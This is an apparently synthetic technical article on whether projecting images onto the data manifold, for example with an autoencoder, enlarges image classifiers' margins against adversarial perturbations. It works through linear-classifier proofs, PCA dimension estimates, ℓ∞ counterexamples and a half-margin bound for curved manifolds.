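# Does projecting inputs onto the data manifold enlarge a classifier's margin? Theory and tests on image models

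## Margins, adversarial examples and the proposal to project inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from many labelled pictures and make few mistakes on new ones. But anyone who can inspect such a network can compute a change to a picture, often too faint for a person to see, that makes the network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to independent work by Biggio and colleagues, who treated it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues, who found it in deep image networks.

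One proposed remedy leaves the network unchanged but first maps each input image to the nearest image that resembles real data. The argument is that adversarial changes work because the network's decision boundary lies very close to real images, and this mapping should push the boundary further away.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. We can treat this list as a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, and a change to the picture as an arrow δ from x to x + δ.

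A network F computes a score, called a logit, for every class at each point of this space, and the class with the highest score is the label. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes from one class to another. The two leading classes must tie there, so *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j by the equation F_i(x) = F_j(x). One equation removes one dimension, so the boundary in CIFAR-10's space has 3,071 dimensions.

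The margin of a correctly classified picture is its distance to the nearest point of that surface. Put as a formula:

margin(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which F gives x + δ a different label from x.

The input-space margin is a distance between images, whereas the logit margin is a difference between scores, and a network can have a large margin of one kind and a small margin of the other. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the nearest point across the boundary need not look like data and can be an image no camera would produce, which matters a great deal for the proposal to project inputs.

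The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The most common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker move every value by up to eight steps. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives a change with ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Moving a single value by 0.5 gives a change of size 0.5 in both norms. This second change is smaller than the first in ℓ2 but about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so margins in different norms need care to compare.

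A classifier can be highly accurate and still have a small margin. Fawzi and colleagues show this with a toy task in which each picture contains either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the "vertical" pictures and darker by a in the "horizontal" ones. A classifier that just adds up the pixels gets every picture right without learning anything about lines. Lowering each pixel of a vertical picture by a brings it to the boundary, and a can be arbitrarily small.

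Random noise would hardly ever reveal the problem, because most directions do not point at the boundary. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that random noise must be longer than the shortest change that flips the label by a factor proportional to √d before it does the same, where d is the number of input dimensions. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

### What attacks and proofs establish

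A linear classifier scores a point x by a weighted sum w·x and assigns the label by the sign of that sum. Its margin at x is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which is easy to compute. Wu and Yu (2019) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that computing the margin exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers instead compute upper and lower bounds on the margin.

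An attack searches for a δ that changes the label, usually by following the slope of the network's scores. If it finds a δ of length 0.3, the margin is at most 0.3. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks this way, to get upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. A failed attack is much less informative, because we can't tell whether there is no label-changing δ within the limit or the search missed one.

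Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attacks of size at most ε. With a perfect attack, this would be the share of images that are correctly classified and have a margin above ε, so measuring it at increasing ε would show how the margins are distributed. Real attacks miss some changes that would cause misclassification, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

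Remedies for adversarial examples are usually compared with adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures during training and adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. This doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack may miss the worst change. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds this drop even between networks of matched architecture.

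Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest label-changing ℓ2 change on 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with these results for a standard and an adversarially trained network:

| ℓ2 size of the change | Standard network, accuracy | Adversarially trained network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

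Nearly half of the images that the standard network classifies correctly lie within 0.1 of its decision boundary. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Adversarial training makes these distances several times larger, but they are still short. All the distances come from a search, so the true margins may be smaller but not larger.

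The other side of the bracket is a certificate, a proved lower bound on the margin at a given picture. The simplest one needs a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let L be such a constant for the difference between the top class's score and the score of any other class. Then

margin(x) ≥ logit margin(x) / L.

At the nearest boundary point, the top class ties with another class, so its lead over that class has fallen by at least the logit margin. Since the lead can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least (logit margin) / L away. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves this for networks whose layers before the last have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In these networks, L is the distance between the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes.

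Without L, a logit margin is nearly useless as a measure of distance. Brau and colleagues plot the region around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The first, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a logit margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The second, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24. The difference between two of its logits can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so this radius corresponds to a logit margin of only 0.34. The second network's logit margin is therefore a thirtieth of the first's, although its distance to the decision boundary is more than three times as large.

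A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is correct. Certificates also tend to understate the margin, because the easy way to get L for a deep network is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers, and the product is usually far too large. A small certificate is therefore no evidence that the margin is small, just as a failed attack is no evidence that it is large.

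### Returning a picture to the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random produces something that looks like television static. Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a flat or curved surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions. Their method tends to underestimate when samples are scarce, so the figure suggests perhaps dozens of dimensions rather than an exact count. Using a different measure, they find that the region a standard network confidently assigns to a single class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. This means the network gives confident answers almost everywhere, including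 in the vast region where it had no training data.

A small change to an image on the data manifold has a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold produces another plausible image, such as one with a thicker stroke or a tilted letter. The perpendicular part follows off-manifold directions, in which real examples do not differ from one another. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, about 3,050 directions are off-manifold.

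In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial changes move a picture along the data manifold or away from it. They built a data set of letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, so that they knew the manifold exactly. Then they attacked small networks trained on these letters and projected each adversarial example back onto the manifold. The projection was almost always the original picture, and the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the change, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle. A rougher test on handwritten characters, which approximated the manifold from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

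This evidence is very encouraging for a cleaning step, but it has two limitations. When Stutz and colleagues projected a letter back, they held its font and class fixed at their true values. A cleaning step in actual use cannot know the class, because that is what the network is used to predict. They also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, which projection would not undo. These were considerably harder to find and changed the picture meaningfully, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

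Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, turn the idea into a statement about margins. Their embedding E sends an input to the nearest point of the manifold M:

E(x) = the point z of M that minimises ‖x − z‖.

In practice, E is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it, trained to reproduce real data with little error. Other versions use a generative model, and researchers often call the projection purification. In each case F∘E, which applies E and then F, replaces F. Its margin, the projected margin, is the distance from a picture x to the nearest x + δ for which F(E(x + δ)) differs from F(E(x)). Chen and colleagues take the smallest such distance over the data set, whereas most experimenters report each picture's distance or an average.

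Their simplest illustration is two-dimensional. The data lie along a line in the plane, and F's boundary crosses that line at a shallow angle, so it runs close to many of the data points. F classifies all the clean points correctly and all the adversarial ones wrongly. Projecting the adversarial points back onto the line restores every correct label. The composed classifier F∘E gives each point in the plane the label of its projection, so its boundary is perpendicular to the data line where F's boundary crosses it. To flip a label, a change must now move the point along the line as far as that crossing. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for linear classifiers that supports this picture.

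"Embedding" has a second meaning in machine learning. Wu and Yu describe a deep network as a map Φ from the input to the values in its last hidden layer, followed by a linear classifier. Many authors would call Φ(x) the embedding of x, but "features" is a safer word here because Φ maps x into a different space, the feature space, and does not return an image to the data manifold. If Φ has Lipschitz constant K, the margin in the input space is at least the margin in feature space divided by K, by the same reasoning as before. If K is unknown, a large feature margin guarantees nothing about the size of the input margin, so Wu and Yu's method enlarges feature margins and restrains the Lipschitz constant together.

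F∘E has its own boundary, so the meaning of an attack's result depends on which boundary the attack searched for. An oblivious attack computes its change on F alone, without accounting for E. An adaptive white-box attack computes its change on F∘E, with full knowledge of both parts. If a change from either attack flips the label of F∘E, its length is an upper bound on the projected margin. But an oblivious attack searches poorly for F∘E's boundary, and it may fail only because E removed a change that was not designed to survive E. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the attacker full access when they re-tested nine defences that adjust the input or the network during classification. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. For one of them, an earlier closed-loop control system by Chen's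 group, it fell from 34.5% to 5.6% at ε = 2/255.

So a picture can be much safer from the changes that used to fool F even though the new boundary is almost as close as the old one. This does not happen in the flat, two-dimensional illustration, but we can't rule it out for photographs, because their manifold is probably curved, nobody knows its exact shape, and a trained E only approximates the projection. When is the projected margin larger than the original, and by how much on real image models?

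## The argument for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier and data on a flat surface, the margins with and without projection have exact formulas, so we can compare them without attacks or certificates. Projection never reduces the ℓ2 margin in this setting. The increase is larger when more of the classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the surface. Ordinary training of a linear classifier often produces weights with no perpendicular component, and then projection adds nothing.

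### The margin before and after projection

Add a constant b to the linear classifier's weighted sum, so that its score at x is s = w·x + b. A change δ moves the score to s + w·δ, so δ reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so δ must have length at least |s|/‖w‖. The change −(s/‖w‖²)w, which runs straight along w, gets there with exactly that length. Hence

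margin of F at x = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Now suppose that the data lie in a flat subspace M with r dimensions, and let the embedding E be the orthogonal projection onto M, written as a matrix P. Projecting a point and then taking its weighted sum gives the same result as projecting the weights first: w·(Pz) = (Pw)·z for every z. The composed classifier's score at z is therefore (Pw)·z + b. This is another linear classifier, with weights Pw in place of w. A data point x already lies in M, so Px = x and its score has not changed. Only the denominator of the margin is different:

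margin of F∘E at x = |w·x + b| / ‖Pw‖.

The ratio of the original margin to the projected margin is ‖Pw‖/‖w‖ at every data point. This is the cosine of the angle between w and the subspace, so it can't exceed 1, and the projected margin is at least as large as the original.

A two-dimensional example shows where the gain comes from. Let the data lie on the first axis, with w = (1, 3), b = 0 and x = (2, 0). The score is 2 and ‖w‖ is √10, so F's margin at x is 2/3.16, or 0.63. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary is (−0.2, −0.6), which is mostly perpendicular to the axis. Projection removes the −0.6 and leaves the point (1.8, 0), which has a score of 1.8, so the label stays the same. The projected weights are Pw = (1, 0), so the projected margin is 2, and an attacker has to move the point to the origin to reach the boundary.

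With more than two classes, each rival class t has its own boundary. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, give the distance to it as the score gap divided by ‖w_t − w_y‖, where y is the current class. The margin is the smallest of these distances. Projection replaces each denominator with ‖P(w_t − w_y)‖, which may change which boundary is nearest but can't reduce any of the distances.

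The second weight in the example, the 3, has no effect on the data because every data point has a zero in that position. A classifier with weights (1, 0) would label the data identically and have a margin of 2 without any embedding. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) builds a general account of adversarial examples on this observation. It uses "tilting" to mean rotating a boundary towards some direction z. If the data do not vary along z, the tilt changes no labels but multiplies every data point's distance to the boundary by the same factor. If the boundary starts perpendicular to the data's subspace, that factor is cos θ for a tilt by an angle θ. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 3) is a tilt of about 72 degrees, whose cosine is 0.32, the ratio of 0.63 to 2. For linear classifiers, projecting the input therefore amounts to undoing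 a tilt.

Tanay and Griffin also show that tilting the boundary hardly affects accuracy even when the data vary slightly along z. For example, normally distributed data might have a millionth as much variance along z as across the original boundary. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the label of only 0.2% of points, but cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

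### Proposition 1 of Chen, Li and Zhang

How large is the ratio for a classifier whose weights have no particular relation to the data? Chen and colleagues answer this for a random hyperplane. They draw each of the d components of its normal vector n (the w of the formulas above) from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. They compare F's margin with what they call the manifold margin, half the shortest distance along M between two data points that F labels differently. Their Proposition 1 states that if M is a linear subspace with r dimensions that contains the data manifold, then

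expected value of (margin of F / manifold margin of F) ≤ √(r/d).

The proof first replaces the manifold margin with the projected margin. The shortest path between two points in a flat subspace is a straight line, and Chen and colleagues argue that half the shortest such distance equals the margin of F∘E. The ratio of the two margins is then the sine of the angle between the boundary and the subspace. This sine equals the length of Pn when n has length 1.

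We still need to bound the average length of a projected random vector. We can rotate the coordinate system so that M is spanned by the first r axes. Then ‖Pn‖² is the sum of r squared components, each with an average of 1/d, so its average is r/d. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of ‖Pn‖ is at most √(r/d).

The proof has three weak spots, though none invalidates the result. First, a normal vector drawn this way has length 1 only on average. Dividing the vector by its length fixes this. The squares of its d components then sum to exactly 1, and by symmetry each square still averages 1/d.

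The argument also replaces the manifold margin with the projected margin, but the two can differ. If one data point is at 2 on a line, another is at −10 and the boundary is at 0, the manifold margin is 6, half the distance between the points, while the projected margin is 2. The inequality still holds because the manifold margin is never smaller than the projected margin. A line segment between two differently labelled points must cross the boundary, and half its length can't be less than the smaller of the two distances to the crossing.

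The choice of data set causes more trouble. Chen and colleagues take all points of M for which |c·x| is at least some threshold, where c is a fixed vector. In a plane, these points form two half-planes separated by an empty strip. A random line through the origin crosses the data unless it is parallel to the strip. Chen and colleagues define a classifier's margin as the smallest distance over the whole data set, so when the line crosses the data, both margins are zero and their ratio is 0/0. The same happens with probability 1 whenever r is at least 2.

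We can avoid this by considering one point instead of the minimum over the data set. At any x in M that is not on the boundary, the ratio of the margin without projection to the margin with it is ‖Pn‖/‖n‖, and its average over random hyperplanes is at most √(r/d). The ratio doesn't depend on x, so it is the same for the smallest margins in any finite data set with no points on the boundary. The proposition is correct in this form. Applying Jensen's inequality to the inverse ratio gives a slightly stronger result, that projection multiplies the margin by at least √(d/r) on average.

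*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a matching result for a fixed linear classifier and a random subspace of dimension m. With high probability, and not just on average, the shortest change within the subspace that alters the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. Only the angle between the weights and the subspace matters, so it makes no difference which of the two is random. When m = 1, the subspace is a single random direction and the factor is √d, the same ratio Fawzi and colleagues had found between random noise and worst-case changes. *Robustness of classifiers* also reports that deep networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet follow the formula closely for random subspaces. This is good evidence that their boundaries are fairly flat near the data, but the subspace that photographs occupy is not random with respect to a network trained on photographs.

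### How many dimensions image data fill

To calculate √(r/d) we need r, and the usual tool for finding it is principal component analysis. This method finds perpendicular directions in the data and ranks them by how much the data vary along each one. Keeping the first r directions gives the r-dimensional flat surface that best fits the data. This surface passes through the average image rather than the origin, but the shift changes only the constant b and does not affect the ratio of the margins.

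In CIFAR-10, about 216 of the 3,072 components hold 95% of the variance. In MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels each, about 153 components do. These give √(r/d) of 0.27 and 0.44, so the projected margin of a random linear classifier would be about 3.8 times the original in CIFAR-10 and 2.3 times in MNIST. With this many dimensions, the ratio varies little between random hyperplanes. For CIFAR-10, it is between 0.24 and 0.29 for about 95% of them.

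The 95% threshold is a convention, however, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) finds that 50 components hold over 80% of the variance in MNIST. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that 16 components hold about 72% of the variance in CIFAR-10. At the other extreme, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the last 74 components of MNIST together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. The training images do not differ in those directions, and leaving out only them keeps 710 dimensions.

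| Data set | Components kept | Share of variance | √(r/d) | Margin of a random linear classifier multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 of 784 | over 80% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| MNIST | 153 of 784 | 95% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| MNIST | 710 of 784 | practically all | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 of 3,072 | about 72% | 0.07 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 216 of 3,072 | 95% | 0.27 | 3.8 |

Only the third row comes close to meeting the premise of Proposition 1, that the subspace contains the data, and the predicted gain there is 5%. In the other rows, projection also moves the clean images. If 5% of the variance lies outside the subspace, the typical distance from an image to the subspace is √0.05, or 22%, of its typical distance from the average image. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter on the 0-to-1 scale, so the ℓ2 distance to the subspace is about 3. Adversarial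 changes of length 0.5 are enough to reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero, so projection changes a clean image several times more than a successful attack does.

Whether this is harmful depends on the classifier. When x lies outside M, projecting it changes the score by w·(Px − x), which can be large exactly when w has large weights in the discarded directions. The same weights make ‖Pw‖/‖w‖ small and the predicted gain large. In the earlier example with w = (1, 3), the point (2, −0.8) lies fairly near the first axis. F scores it −0.4, while F∘E scores it 2 and gives it the opposite label. The projection has corrected an error if the second coordinate is noise, but has introduced one if that coordinate carries information about the class.

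The second case is a real possibility for photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* tested networks on subsets of CIFAR-10's principal components and found that some components with very low variance are useful for classification. Networks given only the first 16 components, which have the highest variance, reach at least 99% accuracy on their training images but classify new images comparatively poorly.

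### Weights that come from training

The value √(r/d) comes from assuming that w is random. The general formula, ‖Pw‖/‖w‖, allows any value from 0 to 1. A random hyperplane would be right about half the time on two equally common classes, so nobody deploys one. For the two most common ways of fitting a linear classifier, the value is exactly 1.

A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. It minimises ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point x_i with label y_i = ±1. The vector w is the sum of Pw, its part inside the data's subspace, and a remainder u perpendicular to that subspace. Because u·x_i = 0 for every training point, u does not affect the constraints, but it adds ½‖u‖² to the objective. The minimum therefore has u = 0, so Pw = w, the ratio is 1, and projection does not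 enlarge the margin. The same argument covers the soft-margin SVM, which tolerates some errors, because its objective, as Bhagoji and colleagues write it, is ½w·w plus penalties that depend on w only through the scores of the training points.

Gradient descent also produces a w in the subspace of the training examples if w starts at zero. It adjusts w in small steps that reduce the training error, and for a linear model the step caused by one training example is a multiple of that example, so w is always a weighted sum of training examples. If w starts somewhere else, training doesn't change the part of its starting value that lies outside the subspace. For instance, if the data lie on the first axis and w starts at (0, 3), training until the first weight is 1 gives the tilted classifier from the earlier example. A penalty on ‖w‖ during training would gradually remove the 3. Two-layer networks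 with random starting weights also keep part of their starting values, in a more complicated way, and the argument for projection is much stronger for them.

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large ‖w‖. They compared the direction of each weight vector w with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Under the strongest regularisation the two were almost parallel, with an angle between them of about 5% of a right angle. Under weak regularisation the angle reached 92% of a right angle, and the adversarial examples lay much closer to the original digits. Tanay and Griffin then sorted the remaining 783 directions by variance into 27 groups of 29. The weakly regularised classifiers put much of their weight into groups with low variance. In the last five groups, where the digits do not vary at all, w had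 no component at any regularisation strength, which follows from the algebra.

Real linear classifiers tilt along directions in which the training data vary a little, so an exact projection leaves the tilt in place. Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with 100 × 100 pictures whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. A soft-margin SVM was mostly unaffected by the corrupted pictures, and its adversarial examples were very weak. A hard-margin SVM fitted every corrupted picture using tiny accidental patterns in the noise, and barely perceptible changes could flip its labels. Its weight vector lies in the span of the training pictures, so projecting inputs onto that span would not have helped.

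Truncating the data more severely does remove this kind of tilt, because it discards low-variance directions as well as empty ones. Bhagoji and colleagues tried this with principal components, training a new classifier on the projected data rather than placing a projection in front of an existing one. On handwritten digits and recordings of human activity, an attacker with full knowledge of the system needed changes up to five times as large to succeed. Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by 0.5–2% in most cases. The gain is useful, but Proposition 1 does not explain it, because the classifier lost access to directions that it would otherwise have used and became less accurate as a result.

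An ordinary linear classifier does put its weights in empty directions in one case, when the data are whitened before training. Whitening is a common step that rescales the data so that every principal component has the same variance. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an invertible linear transformation B of the data has the same effect on an SVM as replacing the penalty ½w·w by ½w·(BBᵀ)⁻¹w. With whitening, the penalty on a weight becomes proportional to the variance in its direction, so weights in nearly empty directions are barely penalized. Tanay and Griffin whitened the 3s and 7s and trained an SVM that misclassified only 1.5% of new digits. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and these components came to dominate w. A change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip a label. Projecting onto the directions in which digits really vary should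 enlarge this margin enormously, though a sensible penalty on w would do the same without adding computation when the classifier is in use.

### A ceiling from the class averages

Fawzi and colleagues proved a limit on linear classifiers that also applies after projection. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that a linear classifier labels every point correctly. The distance from a point x to the boundary is then y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, with y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other. When we average this over all the data, b cancels and we are left with w·(μ₁ − μ₂)/(2‖w‖), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

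average margin ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

A projected linear classifier is still linear, so the ceiling applies to it too. Projecting onto a subspace that contains the data doesn't move the class averages, so the ceiling doesn't change. The classifier that reaches the ceiling, if it makes no errors, has weights parallel to μ₁ − μ₂. That vector lies in the data's subspace, so projection can't improve this classifier.

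Fawzi and colleagues measured both sides of the inequality on images rescaled to length 1. They also measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest image in the other class, which roughly indicates how large a more flexible classifier's margin could be.

| Task | Average margin of a linear SVM | Ceiling for an error-free linear classifier | Distance to nearest picture of the other class |
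|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4s and 5s | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and automobiles | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Multiplying the SVM's 0.04 by the 3.8 that Proposition 1 suggests for CIFAR-10 would give 0.15, more than twice the ceiling. The comparison is rough, because errors loosen the limit. In the general version of the theorem, an additional term grows with the error rate, and this SVM mislabels 14.5% of its training pictures. Still, the table leaves little hope for a large gain from projecting the inputs of a linear classifier that already works reasonably well. The pictures themselves are several times further apart than either margin, so most of the shortfall comes from using a linear classifier in the first place. On the digits, an SVM with a flexible curved boundary had an average margin of 0.32, four times that of the linear one, and made 0.5% errors on new digits where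 the linear one made 7%. (The 0.32 comes from a search, so it is an upper bound.)

### Any classifier on a flat subspace, and the ℓ∞ norm

Part of the argument holds for any classifier F, including a deep network. Let E still be the exact orthogonal projection onto a flat subspace M through the origin that contains x, and suppose that a change δ flips the label of F∘E at x. Projection sends x + δ to x + Pδ, so F must give x + Pδ a different label from x. As Chen and colleagues remark, orthogonal projection never increases ℓ2 distances, so Pδ is no longer than δ. The ℓ2 margin of F∘E at x therefore can't be smaller than that of F.

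The same reasoning gives the exact projected margin. The part of δ outside M doesn't help an attacker, so the best attack stays inside M. If M is the data manifold, the projected margin equals the on-manifold margin, which is the straight-line distance from x to the nearest point on the manifold that F puts in another class. If a network's decision boundary passes close to the data within M, this distance may be tiny, and the guarantee is only that projection doesn't reduce the margin.

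Even this modest guarantee fails for the ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker may change every input value by up to ε, they can change a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ℓ∞ margin is therefore |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives this formula and its ℓ2 counterpart for linear classifiers that act on principal components. Both formulas use the whole system's effective weights on the pixels. Projection can't increase the ℓ2 length of w, but it can increase ‖w‖₁ by spreading one large weight over many pixels.

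A five-dimensional example shows this. Let w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = 0 and x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), with all the data on the line through the origin and x. The score is 2, and ‖w‖ and ‖w‖₁ are both 1, so F's margin is 2 in either norm. Projecting w onto the line gives Pw = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with ‖Pw‖ ≈ 0.71 and ‖Pw‖₁ = 1.5.

| Norm | Margin of F | Margin of F∘E |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2 | 2.83 |
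| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1.33 |

The successful attack on F∘E lowers all five values by 1.33. F alone would withstand it, since F uses only the first value, which is still positive at 0.67. But the projection combines the five changes and moves the point to the origin, so the first value falls by 2. In this case, the embedding creates a weakness that F alone does not have.

Projection can shrink the ℓ∞ margin by a factor that grows with the dimension d. For data on a line and a classifier that uses a single pixel, the worst choice of line divides the margin by (1 + √d)/2, which is about 28 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. However, this requires a weight vector w concentrated on very few pixels. A random w is already spread over all the pixels, so projection can't spread it much further. For the 216-dimensional CIFAR-10 subspace, a short calculation shows that projection increases a typical random classifier's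 ℓ∞ margin at least threefold, compared with 3.8 times in ℓ2.

Steunou and colleagues respond to the ℓ∞ problem by using sparse principal component analysis, which forces each component to draw on only a few pixels. The absolute values of a length-1 vector with k nonzero entries sum to at most √k, so sparse components limit how far a single weight can spread across pixels. They tested sparse and ordinary components on MNIST and a two-class task from CIFAR-10, feeding the components into small nonlinear networks. Under strong attacks, the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one.

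## Curved manifolds and imperfect embeddings

On a flat manifold, orthogonal projection never lengthens a change to the input, and the projected ℓ2 margin equals the on-manifold margin. Photographs probably lie on a curved manifold, where moving each input to the nearest manifold point can lengthen a change, but at most double it. The projected margin is therefore at least half the on-manifold margin. This guarantee holds only if the embedding maps each input exactly to its nearest manifold point, and a trained autoencoder does not do this.

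### The half-margin bound

Let x be a data point on M with on-manifold margin m, and let E return the nearest point of M in the same norm that measures δ. Since x lies on M at distance ‖δ‖ from x + δ, the nearest point of M can't be further away than that. So E moves x + δ by at most ‖δ‖, and the triangle inequality gives

‖E(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖E(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖δ‖ ≤ 2‖δ‖.

If δ flips the label of F∘E, then E(x + δ) is a manifold point that F puts in another class, so it is at least m away from x. Hence ‖δ‖ ≥ m/2. In the other direction, an attacker can always move x straight to the nearest manifold point of another class, which E leaves in place. Together,

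m/2 ≤ projected margin ≤ m.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of M, so it holds when M is curved, in several pieces, or only the finite set of training images.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the bound for images from a generator g, a function that turns a list z of random numbers into an image. Here M is the set of all images that g can produce. The paper's modified classifier, F∘E, returns F's label for the generated image nearest to the input. By Theorem 2, its margin is at least half of F's on-manifold margin m, in any norm. The paper presents this as a way to make any classifier more robust, but F's own margin can be as large as m, and projection could then halve it without contradicting the theorem. The theorem guarantees an increase only where m is more than twice F's margin.

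Fawzi and colleagues also measured both distances on generated images of house numbers (the SVHN data set) and of CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the 25th percentile of each distance as a percentage of a typical image's length. The last column is half the on-manifold margin divided by F's margin.

| Data and network | On-manifold margin | Margin of F | Minimum gain from exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
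| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 4.2 times |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.1 times |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 10 times |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 15 times |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 2.1 times |

This is very encouraging for the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but the on-manifold margins come from a search, so the true margins and the gains could be smaller. The margins are also small in absolute terms. A CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of roughly 30 on the 0-to-1 scale, so half of 0.59% of that length is only about 0.1. F's margins here are several times smaller than those Paiton and colleagues found on real photographs, so generated images may lie unusually close to the boundary.

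The half-margin bound no longer applies when projection uses the ℓ2 norm and attacks are limited in the ℓ∞ norm. Autoencoders usually learn to minimise squared error, an ℓ2 criterion, while the most common attacks have an ℓ∞ limit. With this combination, the worst-case line in 3,072 dimensions from the previous section has an ℓ∞ projected margin of about m/28.

### A limit on the on-manifold margin

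The half-margin bound is of little use if m is small, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that m can't be large when a smooth generator produces the data. Suppose that z consists of n independent standard normal numbers, that g has Lipschitz constant L, and that F divides the generated images into two equally common classes, A and B.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a set contains half of the probability, the points within distance 2 of it contain at least 97.7%. So at most 2.3% of all z belong to class A and lie further than 2 from class B, and the same holds with the classes swapped. For at least 95% of images, a step of length 2 in z is therefore enough to change the class, and it moves the image by at most 2L. If there are more classes and none holds over half of the data, the proportion is still above 80%.

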